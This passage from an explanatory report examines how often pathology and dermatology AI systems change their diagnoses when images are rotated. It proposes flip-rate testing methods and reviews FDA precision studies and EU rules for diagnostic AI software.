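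Fu and colleagues report a larger reduction, from 87 to 38 million weights, with accuracy on photographs rising from 77.2 to 80.3 per cent. However, their baseline was weak. It scored below a standard transformer a quarter of its size, and DeiT-B, another standard transformer with 86 million weights, reached 81.8 per cent.

The closest medical test of these less compute-intensive layers used white blood cells. Nordström and colleagues continued training a smaller pair of networks, with about 300 million and 175 million weights, on some 350,000 images of blood and bone marrow. The invariant network did better on most measures. Rotating the test images hardly changed the standard network's accuracy, as expected for cells that have no right way up. Nordström and colleagues did not report how many individual cells changed predicted class.

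### Building symmetry in or learning it

Nobody appears to have published a large pathology foundation model with an equivariant architecture. The Yale team suggest Equi-ViT as a possible starting point for one. The team that tested the nine foundation models left comparing them with a matched equivariant model to future work.

Current models have little instability left for a new architecture to remove, and unstandardised stain colours reduce their accuracy far more than orientation does. A developer who has the budget for one new training run may gain more from slides with more varied staining than from a new architecture. Chen and colleagues, who tested the nine foundation models, conclude that invariant embeddings are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for stable predictions.

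Exact invariance is sufficient for stable predictions under the transformations it covers, since any classifier gives identical answers to identical embeddings. It is not necessary, because a wide margin between classes also keeps predictions stable. But the guarantee for any classifier is the best reason to build symmetry into a foundation model. Its developers do not know which classifiers hospitals will later train on it, and some of those classifiers will have few training cases and narrow margins. An invariant embedding keeps all their predictions from changing under quarter turns and mirroring, whereas a learned margin has to be wide enough for each new task.

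Theory also favours built-in symmetry, though less strongly for models this large. Fu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap between training and test error whose main term is proportional to

1 / √(n × t),

where n is the number of training images and t the number of turned and mirrored positions. Eight positions lower this limit as much as eight times more training images would. A limit of this kind does not predict the actual error, and for a model trained on two billion patches, eight times more data may add little.

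Test-time averaging over eight views already gives existing models the same guarantee for a patch's final answer, at eight times the computation. An equivariant transformer would give it in a single pass, probably with less computation than a standard transformer, but would require a new training run. Nordström and colleagues found that DINOv2, the training method behind most pathology foundation models, worked with their equivariant layers without retuning, and that training ran about 20 per cent faster for a model the size of Virchow.

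Most sections lie at angles that the guarantee does not cover. At 45 degrees, Nordström and colleagues' invariant network lost 5.4 points on photographs, and the standard one lost 13.1. By their formula, linear layers built for 45-degree steps would need about one-ninth as many multiplications as ordinary ones, an even larger reduction than for quarter turns. But a square grid of tiles does not line up with itself after a 45-degree turn, so the extra orientations would not make the network exactly stable at that angle.

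## How should stability be tested before a system is used on patients?

No network design guarantees the same answer at every angle, so hospitals or developers have to measure how often the answers change. To do this, they run the complete system on the same cases several times, each time after a change that should not affect the diagnosis, and count the cases whose reported result differs. Asif and colleagues argue that even an independent test set may not be enough to judge a system, and that developers should also carry out a "fragility analysis" of how it responds to small changes. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues proposed their stress test for prostate cancer as a step in the clinical validation of any diagnostic model.

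### Choosing the changes and the cases

Each change made to a test image should occur in practice and not alter the correct answer. Images of tissue slides can be rotated by any angle or mirrored. Chest X-rays can be tilted by a few degrees but not mirrored. Resolution can be changed only if the system receives the correct microns per pixel (mpp), so a wrong mpp label needs a separate test.

Where possible, the size of each change should come from measurements. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, built a reference library of stain properties from an existing dataset. They then tested, under four staining conditions, 306 models that detect microsatellite instability (a sign of faulty DNA repair) in colorectal cancer. Rotation needs no such library, because a section can lie at any angle and the test can cover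 the full circle. Elphick and colleagues used steps of 15 degrees, which give 24 positions, including the odd multiples of 45 degrees. Embeddings moved most at those angles, and a test limited to quarter turns would miss them.

The test should use cases that the system was not trained on. One of the six test sets in the prostate study came from the network's training data, and the network lost less accuracy on that set than on the others under every alteration. The test should also include cases that the system gets wrong. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues kept only correctly classified patches, so they could not see a wrong answer turn into a right one.

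Difficult cases are worth collecting as a separate group. In the prostate study, the tumour patches that the network missed after blurring mostly contained a single gland or less, or well-differentiated cancer that resembles benign tissue. Rotation may affect other patches, but these are a sensible place to start. The flip rate for difficult cases needs to be reported separately, because a test set with many of them overstates the rate for ordinary patients.

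### Turning the tissue without damaging the image

Software that turns a finished patch by 30 degrees leaves its corners empty. The slide still contains the missing tissue, so the software should go back and read a larger region. For a patch w pixels wide turned by an angle θ, that region must be at least

w × (|cos θ| + |sin θ|)

pixels wide. A 224-pixel patch needs 306 pixels at 30 degrees and 317 at 45. The software works out where the corners of the turned patch fall inside the region and extracts the tilted square.

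Researchers already cut rotated training patches from larger regions. *Cribriform pattern detection in prostate histopathological images using deep learning models* (2019) took patches at 60 and 120 degrees from regions about 5,000 pixels wide. *Deep Multi-Scale U-Net Architecture and Label-Noise Robust Training Strategies* (2022) used regions 1,444 pixels wide for patches of 1,024. A patch of that size needs 1,448 pixels when rotated by 45 degrees, so its extreme corners fall about two pixels outside the region. This hardly matters in training, but a test should leave a small margin.

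Re-reading the tilted patch from the scan fills the corners but still requires interpolation, which adds blur. If the scan is finer than the network's input, the software can rotate and shrink the patch in one step. Upright patches are shrunk the same way, so the tilted ones end up with little extra blur. The software should not save the tilted patches as JPEG files, because compressing them again is a separate change, and Yajnik and colleagues found compression far more harmful than rotation.

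Two controls help to separate the effect of the angle from these side effects:

- Quarter turns and mirror images only rearrange the pixels, so the network alone is responsible for any flip they cause. The researchers in *Deep Transfer Learning for Texture Classification in Colorectal Cancer Histology* (2020) restricted their training rotations to quarter turns because of interpolation problems.
- Shifting an upright patch by half a pixel in both directions makes each new pixel an average of four neighbours. This blurs the patch without turning it. If the system flips as often after this shift as after a 30-degree turn, blur is the likely cause.

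If the only tumour in a patch lies in a corner, tilting the patch can move the tumour out of the frame, and the prediction should then change. Patches that lose their tumour this way should not count towards the flip rate.

### Recording the scores

The test should record both the score and the predicted class at every angle, and apply the decision threshold that the system will use in the clinic. Young and colleagues used a threshold of 0.209 for one set of skin photographs. At that threshold, a lesion whose score rose from 0.15 to 0.25 under rotation would change class, but a test with a threshold of 0.5 would count the prediction as stable.

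Accuracy alone can hide these changes completely. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two tumours score 0.6 and 0.4. After a quarter turn they score 0.4 and 0.6. Accuracy is 50 per cent both times, yet both tumours have flipped. They appear as cases A and B in this invented record of four tumours:

| Tumour | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 | right, then wrong |
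| B | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.20 | wrong, then right |
| C | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.10 | always right |
| D | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.04 | always wrong |

The system finds two of the four tumours at every angle, so its accuracy never changes. Real data show a milder version of the same effect. On the 31-class tissue task of Chen and colleagues, averaging eight views changed 4.4 per cent of the foundation models' answers but raised balanced accuracy by only 0.5 points, because corrections and new errors largely cancelled each other out.

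### Turning the record into measures

The flip rate is the share of cases that change class. If f(θ) is a case's score at angle θ and t is the threshold, the case flips when

lowest f(θ) ≤ t < highest f(θ).

Two of the four tumours, A and B, get a different prediction at one or more angles, which gives a flip rate of 50 per cent. A less strict measure is the share of rotated copies whose prediction differs from the original's. A and B each differ at 60 and 90 degrees, so the share is 4 of 12 copies, or 33 per cent. Adding angles to the test can raise the first measure but never lower it, so a flip rate means little unless the number of angles is also reported.

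Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues point out that a pathologist will normally review tissue that the system marks as tumour, but the system gives no warning when it misses a tumour. Results should therefore also list flips from tumour to benign separately.

A case's spread is how much its scores vary across the angles. The table uses the range, but the standard deviation also works and is less affected by a single extreme value. The spread shows instability even when no score crosses the threshold, as with tumour C.

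Worst-case accuracy is the share of cases that the system gets right at every angle. In the table, only tumour C qualifies, so worst-case accuracy is 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent at any single angle.

Embedding distance is useful before anyone has trained a diagnostic classifier. For the embeddings z of the upright patch and z′ of the turned one, the cosine distance is

1 − (z · z′) / (|z| |z′|).

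It suits comparisons between foundation models, but Chen and colleagues showed that it is a poor substitute for counting prediction flips. In their study, the entropy of a single prediction on the upright patch predicted flips well (AUC 0.925), so a developer can estimate which patches are at risk before rotating any of them.

### Testing whole slides

Slide-level predictions should be tested separately, because stable patch results do not guarantee a stable result for the slide. To simulate a section mounted at a different angle, the software should rotate the whole patch grid over the tissue and rerun the complete system, including tissue detection, any colour correction and the step that combines the patches. This gives each slide a score and a class at every angle, which can be compared using the same measures as for patches. Shifting the unrotated grid by half a patch is a good control,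 because it changes the patch boundaries without rotating the patches.

Before comparing tumour maps, the software must rotate each map back to the original orientation, as the survey *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* describes. Otherwise, a perfectly equivariant network, whose map rotates with the image, would look unstable.

Testing a slide of 10,000 patches at 24 angles takes 240,000 runs of the network. Developers can save work by storing the embeddings and reusing them. Chen and colleagues computed the embeddings of all eight versions of each test patch once, then used them to test every classifier. A hospital that has bought a finished product usually cannot do this and may have to test fewer angles.

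### Searching for the worst change

A fixed list of angles works for rotation alone, but the number of combinations multiplies when the test also varies the zoom, stain and focus. Foote, Asif and colleagues (2022), in *REET*, described a software toolbox that searches for damaging combinations of settings instead of trying them all. Its search solves

maximise L(f(T(x; φ)), y) over all φ with d(φ, φ₀) ≤ ε.

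Here x is a patch with correct answer y, T is the type of change, and φ is its setting, such as the angle. The function L measures how wrong the network's answer is. The distance d measures how far φ is from φ₀, the setting that leaves the image unchanged, and ε is the largest distance allowed. For rotation with a limit of 30 degrees, the program tries angles between −30 and 30 and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

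REET tries random rotations instead of following the network's gradients. Random search needs no access to the network's weights, so a hospital can use it on a commercial product. Because it can miss the worst rotation, its result is a lower bound on the possible damage.

REET reports the fooling rate, the share of patches whose predicted label the search manages to change. Yajnik and colleagues, from the same group, summarised their searches with the Perturbation Performance Index, the average AUC over widening limits. With the limits rescaled so that 0 is the smallest and 1 the largest, and AUC(τ) as the result on the altered patches at limit τ, the index is

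PPI = ∫ AUC(τ) dτ from 0 to 1 ≈ (1/L) × the sum of AUC(τ₁) to AUC(τ_L),

where L is now the number of limits tested. If the AUC is 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91 at five limits, the index is 0.95. A developer who stopped after the third limit would report 0.97 for the same network, so two indices are comparable only if they cover the same range.

Like the AUC, the index ignores the decision threshold. Because the search is for greater error, it also misses cases that change from wrong to right. A hospital therefore needs the flip rate as well.

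### How many cases are enough?

Young and colleagues found that 16 of 101 lesions flipped, or 15.8 per cent. A different 101 patients would have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 16/101 and n = 101, the interval runs from about 10 to 24 per cent. The true rate could plausibly be one lesion in ten or nearly one in four.

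Finding no flips in a test does not rule out a low flip rate. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the rate after no flips in n cases is 3/n, so showing that fewer than one case in a thousand flips takes about 3,000 cases without a flip.

These calculations assume independent cases, and patches from one slide are not independent. Three of the prostate test sets had 120,000 patches each, but all came from the same 51 patients with one slide each. If m patches per slide have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of cases is the total divided by

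1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With about 2,350 patches per slide and a correlation of only 0.05 between patches from the same slide, the 120,000 patches provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A simple way to account for this is to draw whole patients at random, with replacement, recalculate the flip rate, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results gives an interval that reflects the number of patients.

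### Stable but wrong

Tumour D has the smallest range of the four tumours in the table, but the system misses it every time. Young and colleagues put such lesions in a separate category, "consistently wrong". A test that reports only flips would count them as successes.

Agreement between different networks doesn't prove that a prediction is correct either. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports 823 skin images that every model it tested misclassified. In 100,000 simulations where errors fell on images at random, the number of images that every model misclassified was typically between 0 and 3. The models may have made the same errors because they share training data and designs, or because the images are misleading.

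A network can also give a stable, confident answer for a disease that was not in its training data. Young and colleagues trained their main skin model only on melanomas and moles. When shown actinic keratoses, which are rough patches of sun-damaged skin, it predicted melanoma about as confidently as it did for real melanomas. Testing should therefore measure both stability and accuracy on the kinds of patients the hospital treats.

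### What to do with a case that flips

The simplest rule is to send every case whose answer changes to a human reader. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that these cases contain more errors. On the 31-class task, averaging eight views corrected 1.42 answers for every one it made wrong, so the original answer was wrong for at least 59 per cent of the patches that changed, compared with roughly 26 per cent of all patches. But only 4.4 per cent of patches changed, so the rule would miss at least about five-sixths of the errors.

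A flip does not show which of the two answers is right, and Chen and colleagues could not predict flips from the original view. This is a good reason to refer the case instead of letting the software pick an answer. Referring cases is practical when the prediction is for a whole slide, because each flip adds one reading. A pathologist can't review several hundred flipped patches one by one, but software can mark them on the slide. The system in *A generalized deep learning framework for whole-slide image segmentation and analysis* calculates the variance of its predictions over rotations and mirror images so that pathologists can concentrate on uncertain regions.

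The spread of scores could also flag cases where the prediction comes close to flipping. The review *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* describes an early test by Ayhan and Berens, who ran a network for diabetic eye disease on 128 altered copies of each photograph. When they referred the cases with the widest spread to an expert, the AUC on the remaining cases rose. The copies differed in cropping, size and colour, so the test is indirect evidence about rotation.

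The evidence from tissue is less encouraging. Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, trained a CNN to find tumour in lymph node patches. They ran it on 50 copies of each patch with random quarter turns, mirroring, rescaling, colour changes and noise. They then asked how well three warning signs separated wrong predictions from right ones at a threshold of 0.5 (AUC):

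| Test patches | Single score close to 0.5 | Wide spread over 50 copies | Average score close to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch hospitals, as in training | 0.798 | 0.812 | 0.807 |
| Swedish hospital | 0.779 | 0.764 | 0.788 |

At the Dutch hospitals, the spread was a slightly better warning sign than the single score, which needs no extra runs. At the Swedish hospital, it was slightly worse. One likely reason for the small difference is that scores near 0.5 change most easily and are also most often wrong, so the spread adds little new information. All the warning signs were weak on lobular carcinoma, a less common breast cancer that the network also detected less well. The average score reached only 0.669 for lobular carcinoma, compared with 0.842 for the common ductal type.

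Whether a small spread in predictions indicates accuracy also depends on the task. *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures* (MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2026) tested four networks that predict how patients with head and neck cancer will fare after radiotherapy. Each network received 50 copies of each patient's data, randomly altered with changes such as rotations and mirroring. Predictions with a small spread were more accurate for survival and tumour control, but not for swallowing problems or dry mouth. Averaging the predictions across copies also lowered the AUC for swallowing problems from 0.88 to 0.80. MacRae and colleagues think the alterations suited some inputs poorly, since noise that is realistic in a CT scan may be unrealistic in a map of radiation dose.

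A hospital should check any warning sign on its own cases before relying on it. To check the spread of predictions over rotation angles, it can remove the cases with the widest spread step by step and measure accuracy on the rest. It should compare the result with removing the same number of cases at random, and with removing the cases that the score from a single prediction ranks as most uncertain. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* made the random comparison for eye photographs. With the most uncertain fifth removed, accuracy on the rest was at least 90 per cent, against about 87 per cent after random removal. The paper estimated uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network, but the same check works for the spread over angles.

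## What reliability does clinical use require?

American and European rules require diagnostic software to give repeatable results, but they set no maximum rate of changed answers and do not mention image rotation or scaling. Decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are a better guide to what regulators accept. The agency has authorised three prostate cancer products whose answers changed for about 3 to 13 per cent of slides when laboratories rescanned them. Those tests kept the tissue at the same angle, so they did not measure the effect of rotation. How much a changed answer matters depends on how the software combines its patch scores and on whether a doctor can check the result.

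### From a patch to a treatment

The FDA authorised Paige Prostate in September 2021 to help pathologists find cancer in prostate needle biopsies. The agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, describes how pathologists use the software. The pathologist first reads the scanned slide and decides whether it shows cancer. The software scores the slide and compares the score with a fixed threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the software labels the slide suspicious and marks the point most likely to be cancer; if it is below, the software gives no location. When the software labels a slide suspicious but the pathologist found no cancer, the pathologist looks again, starting at the marked point, and may order further stains. The pathologist then writes the report that doctors use to decide treatment.

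A flipped prediction for one patch affects the patient only if it carries through each of these steps, and the rule for combining patch scores has the largest effect on whether it does. *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer* (2021), a briefing from NICE, which evaluates treatments for the English health service, describes the product's method as multiple instance learning. The combining rules used in multiple instance learning range from taking the highest patch score to averaging all of them.

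In a hypothetical slide of 5,000 patches, one patch contains a small tumour and scores 0.55 as scanned but 0.45 after a 90-degree rotation. Every other patch scores 0.05 at both angles.

| Rule for the slide score | As scanned | After a quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| Highest patch score | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Weighted average, with 30% of the weight on the tumour patch | 0.200 | 0.170 |
| Plain average | 0.05010 | 0.05008 |

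With a threshold of 0.5, the flip changes the slide from suspicious to not suspicious under the highest-score rule. The plain average changes by only 0.10 / 5,000, or 0.00002. It is stable here because the tumour has little effect on it, raising the slide score only from 0.05000 to 0.05010. Plain averages therefore suit features that extend over much of the tissue, while finding a small tumour requires a rule that gives a few patches a great deal of influence.

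The highest-score rule also produces false alarms. If each of 5,000 benign patches has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold at a given angle, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 39 per cent.

A similar effect appears when software combines slide results into one result for a patient. Galen Second Read, which the FDA cleared in January 2025, rechecks prostate biopsies that a pathologist has called benign. According to the decision summary in Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™*, it correctly left 91.6 per cent of benign slides unflagged, but only 46.9 per cent of benign cases. Cases in the study averaged 17 slides. If one flagged slide is enough to flag a case, and the errors were independent, only about 22 per cent of benign cases would have gone unflagged. The real figure is higher because false alarms cluster in certain patients.

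Averaging patch scores into a slide score cancels errors only when some are positive and others negative. Suppose that rotating the tissue moves each of 5,000 patch scores up or down at random, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The change in their average then has a standard deviation of 0.05 / √5,000, or about 0.0007. But if every patch score rises by 0.02, the average also rises by 0.02, however many patches there are.

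### The most exposed tasks

Small tumours and tiny lymph node metastases give the software few patches on which to base a prediction. At 0.5 mpp, a tumour half a millimetre across is four or five 224-pixel patches wide, and a thin strand of the same length may fill no more than that in total. Tumours of this size are common enough that the Paige studies deliberately included many of them. In the accuracy study, the software classified 9 of 311 cancer slides as benign and marked the wrong location on 8 more.

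Counts of dividing cells are vulnerable to prediction instability because one missed cell can change a tumour's grade. Suppose the grade rises at ten dividing cells, a tumour has exactly ten, and the network detects each of them at 95 per cent of angles, independently of the others. It then finds all ten at only about 60 per cent of angles (0.95¹⁰). Lafarge and colleagues found that detection varied most for elongated cells, which suggests that some cells would be detected at fewer than 95 per cent of angles.

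Categories with cut-offs have the same weakness, and one authorised product shows it clearly. ArteraAI Prostate, which the FDA authorised in July 2025, estimates the risk that a prostate cancer will spread within ten years. Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate* reproduces its decision summary. The software computes a raw score for the patient and applies two cut-offs, C₁ and C₂:

- low risk if the score is at most C₁
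- intermediate risk if it is above C₁ and at most C₂
- high risk if it is above C₂.

Three laboratories each scanned the same 52 samples five times. The raw scores varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 6.1 per cent of the mean for any sample, but seven samples fell into more than one risk category. The sample with the largest variation never changed category, because its scores were far enough from the cut-offs. Another varied by only 1.2 per cent, yet was classified as low risk in nine scans and intermediate risk in six. One sample was classified as intermediate risk in all ten scans at two laboratories and as low risk in all five at the third.

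Software that triages skin lesions from a single photograph cannot average predictions across patches, and often no second reader is available at the time. In the tests by Young and colleagues, every lesion whose prediction flipped would have received a different recommendation depending on which image the software analyzed.

### Would a changed answer harm anyone?

Pathologists catch many flipped predictions before they reach the patient. In the clinical study of Paige Prostate, 16 pathologists each read 171 cancer slides and 356 benign ones, first alone and then with the software. Reading alone, they called an average of 18 cancer slides benign. After seeing the software's result, they changed 13.3 of those to "cancer" or "defer" (a request for more information). They dropped a correct suspicion after seeing the result on an average of only 0.75 slides.

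A flip from suspicious to not suspicious therefore rarely causes a miss by itself. It mostly removes a second chance to catch a cancer that the pathologist has overlooked. Suppose rotation caused such flips on 3 per cent of cancer slides. Pathologists missed 10.5 per cent of cancer slides unaided, so if flips and misses were unrelated, they would coincide on 0.105 × 0.03, or about three cancer slides in a thousand. They are probably related, because small tumours are difficult for both pathologists and the model. If the flip rate were 15 per cent on the slides that pathologists miss, flips and misses would coincide on about 16 cancer slides in a thousand.

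Those figures overstate the risk per patient, because about half of the study's cancer slides had tumours of 0.5 millimetres or less, and a patient typically has 12 to 14 biopsies, several of which may contain cancer. The FDA notes that the study did not measure the effect on the final diagnosis. The calculation assumes that pathologists read as carefully in daily practice as they did in the study. If they came to rely on the software and spent less time on slides it had not marked, a flip could do more harm.

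A pathologist's review gives weaker protection when the software predicts the future. A pathologist who approves an ArteraAI report confirms that the slide contains cancer, but cannot see a ten-year risk in the tissue. In the clinical study, 3.3 per cent of low-risk patients developed distant metastases within ten years, compared with 28.1 per cent of high-risk patients. A wrong category could influence whether a patient has aggressive treatment or regular check-ups. The FDA's risk assessment lists patient mismanagement as a probable result of a category that is too high or too low. The FDA also expects doctors to weigh other factors.

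The rotation studies counted how often predictions changed when stored images were rotated. They did not follow patients' treatment, and none documents an injured patient. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists mandatory reporting of harm by manufacturers among the controls that apply to every medical device in the United States. But a laboratory normally scans a section at one angle and sees one prediction. If the software missed a tumour because of the tissue's orientation, nobody would have reason to suspect that cause, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that no harm occurs.

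### A larger risk: which hospital made the slide

Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, and foundation models pick up these differences. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) introduced PathoROB, a benchmark for measuring this problem. It contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes. The researchers found shortcomings in all 20 foundation models they tested.

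HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reports that simple classifiers trained on the embeddings correctly predicted which hospital a patch came from for 88 to 98 per cent of patches, depending on the model. In a collection from four hospitals, guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Phikon-v2's embeddings separated lymph node patches by hospital before they separated tumour from normal tissue, while Virchow2's did the reverse. Phikon-v2's embeddings also changed most under rotation, measured by cosine distance, in tests by Elphick and colleagues, but one model cannot establish that the two weaknesses tend to occur together.

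Being able to identify the hospital does no harm unless a classifier uses that information. To test whether one would, the researchers trained classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis coincided. A classifier that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal. The experiment used only patches and involved no patients. Choosing a more robust foundation model or correcting the embeddings afterwards made such errors much less common but did not eliminate them.

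One reason to expect hospital differences to be more dangerous than rotation is that they can correlate with the diagnosis. A cancer centre supplies more tumour slides than a community clinic, so a network that recognises the centre's staining can score well in training without using any features of the tumour. The angle of a section is usually unrelated to the disease, so a network can't use it in the same way. Skin may be an exception because some laboratories place every section the same way up, so the angle could help a network identify the laboratory.

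The second reason is that hospital differences affect every patch on a slide and can push thousands of patch scores in the same direction, which averaging does not remove. Rotation also turns every patch by the same angle, but its effect on the score depends on what each patch contains, so more of it should cancel out in the average.

Yajnik and colleagues found that stain changes harmed foundation models far more than rotation did. The false alarm rate of Paige Prostate, an authorised product, also varied with the slides' origin. It wrongly flagged 3.3 per cent of benign slides from the hospital that supplied its training slides, and 8.1 per cent of those from 217 other sites. The product's summary attributes the false alarms to blur from uneven tissue thickness, pen marks and other artifacts. The software detected cancer about equally well in both groups.

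Some caution about the PathoROB benchmark is warranted because several of the researchers behind it work at Aignostics, a Berlin company that develops foundation models and uses PathoROB scores to promote its own. The data and code are public, though, so competitors can check the results.

### What the FDA requires, and what manufacturers tested

The FDA places software that helps pathologists read slides in class II, for moderate-risk devices. The regulation, 21 CFR 864.3750 (eCFR, *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*), requires a precision study, which tests whether repeated measurements agree. The study must cover variation between operators, between scans on one scanner, between scanners and between sites, using difficult cases like those expected in practice. Manufacturers must also train the software on slides that reflect differences in tissue preparation,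 and warn users of situations in which it may fail.

The regulation does not mention rotation, orientation, magnification or scale. It sets no minimum level of agreement and leaves the FDA to judge whether the results are acceptable. A separate regulation for prognostic software such as ArteraAI requires only "appropriate precision and reproducibility".

All three manufacturers tested precision by scanning the same glass slides again. Paige and Ibex, the maker of Galen Second Read, scanned each slide three times on one scanner and also once on each of three scanners. Artera used one scanner at each of three sites. The published agreement tables are detailed enough to work out how many slides changed their answer:

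| Product | Slides or samples | Changed on the same scanner | Changed across scanners or sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate | 71 | 4 or 5 | 6 |
| Galen Second Read | 77 | 2 | 4 to 6 |
| ArteraAI Prostate | 52 | 6 | 7 |

Paige, for example, classified 32 of 36 benign slides correctly in all three scans on the same scanner. The scans produced one, two and three errors, so its result changed between scans for at least three of the other four slides, as well as for one cancer slide.

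The rates are uncertain because the tests were small. Five changes in 71 slides is 7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 15 per cent. Even if there had been no changes in 71 slides, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 4 per cent. The ArteraAI figure is high partly because the test deliberately included six samples close to a cut-off.

These changes came entirely from the scan, since the software always gives the same output for the same file. A second scan differs slightly in focus, brightness and position, but the section stays on the glass at the angle where the technician laid it, so re-scanning does not test the effect of rotating the section. None of the three precision studies describes any change of orientation. Later products may not be tested for it either, because most AI devices reach the American market by being shown to be substantially equivalent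 to one already on sale. Galen Second Read, for example, used Paige Prostate as its comparison and had a very similar precision study.

The agency controls scale much more tightly, although the regulation does not mention it. All three authorisations specify the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner, and ArteraAI's summary fixes the resolution at 0.25 mpp. This reduces the risk that software will read a slide at the wrong magnification. Artera can add other scanners if it assesses them under a predetermined change control plan, which sets out a manufacturer's future changes and how it will test them. Such a plan could sensibly include a scale test, and a rotation test whenever a company replaces its network.

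The FDA's broader advice on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft, dated January 2025 and marked "Not for Implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, a legal commentary, says the draft recommends evaluating repeatability and reproducibility "when feasible and appropriate", possibly with simulated data. Digitally rotated slides would seem to qualify. The draft also recommends separate results for each clinical site and type of scanning equipment, which addresses differences between hospitals more directly than slide orientation.

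### What the European Union requires

Pathology software in the European Union falls under the regulation on in-vitro diagnostics, which covers tests on samples taken from the body. The regulation requires manufacturers to design software for repeatable and reliable performance, and treats repeatability and reproducibility as part of a test's analytical performance. It does not specify which changes to an image a manufacturer must test.

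Article 15 of the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. It sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify which image changes a system must tolerate, so what counts as "appropriate" will depend largely on technical standards and on the bodies that assess each product.

This requirement does not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). It postponed the requirement to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices and in-vitro diagnostics (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). According to a European Parliament summary, the delay is meant to ensure that standards and support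 measures are in place first.

The rules that apply this requirement to medical software may also change. Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a law firm's analysis written before the amending law was adopted, says that these products remain high-risk. But in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the medical device rules their main framework. If lawmakers accept this, the details of a robustness test may be settled under those rules instead of the AI Act.

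In 2023, Asif and colleagues listed the lack of uniform standards and of strict, problem-specific evaluation protocols among the obstacles to using AI in pathology. PathoROB is becoming one such standard, and the developers of some new foundation models publish their scores on it. But it measures how strongly a model's embeddings reflect the hospital an image came from, so a model could do well on PathoROB and still change its answer when a patch is rotated.

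### Should the rules name rotation?

The best argument for a specific requirement is that existing tests cannot detect the problem. A manufacturer can fully meet the current US requirement without learning how its software responds to a rotated tissue section.

Testing would also take little extra work. Manufacturers already have slides with known diagnoses for their precision studies. Running 71 slides at 24 angles takes 1,704 analyses but no new glass or staining, and no new expert labels because the correct answer stays the same. The results can be compared with those from re-scanning. If turning the tissue changes the answer no more often than scanning it again, rotation adds little to a variability that the FDA has already accepted, but users should know if it changes the answer several times as often.

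One objection to a rule about rotation is that it would direct effort to a minor hazard. Differences in staining and between hospitals reduce accuracy more, and manufacturers might prioritize whatever the rules list. The list could also grow indefinitely, since there is an equally good case for including folds, air bubbles, pen marks and blur. General wording lets reviewers ask for whichever test suits the product. The American regulation already refers to slide processing and total variability, so the FDA could request a rotation test without amending it.

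Testing is also hard to standardise. A laboratory cannot remount a section at another angle, and a neighbouring section from the same block contains slightly different tissue. Manufacturers would therefore have to rotate the images with software, and a good product could fail if the protocol allowed blur or empty corners.

A pass mark for the flip rate would also be a problem, because the rate depends heavily on the cases tested. A manufacturer could lower it by choosing obvious tumours and clearly benign tissue. Human readers don't provide a stable benchmark either. In the Paige study, each of the 16 pathologists reading alone flagged between 125 and 165 of the same 171 cancer slides as cancer or in need of more information.

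These objections apply more to a fixed limit than to testing. Requiring manufacturers to measure the flip rate under rotation and publish it in the product's labelling, alongside accuracy and a description of the cases, would avoid most of them. This would be a small addition in the United States, where labelling must already include a detailed summary of performance testing. The argument for this requirement is strongest for software that predicts risk or treatment response, because the pathologist who signs the report cannot check these predictions against the slide.
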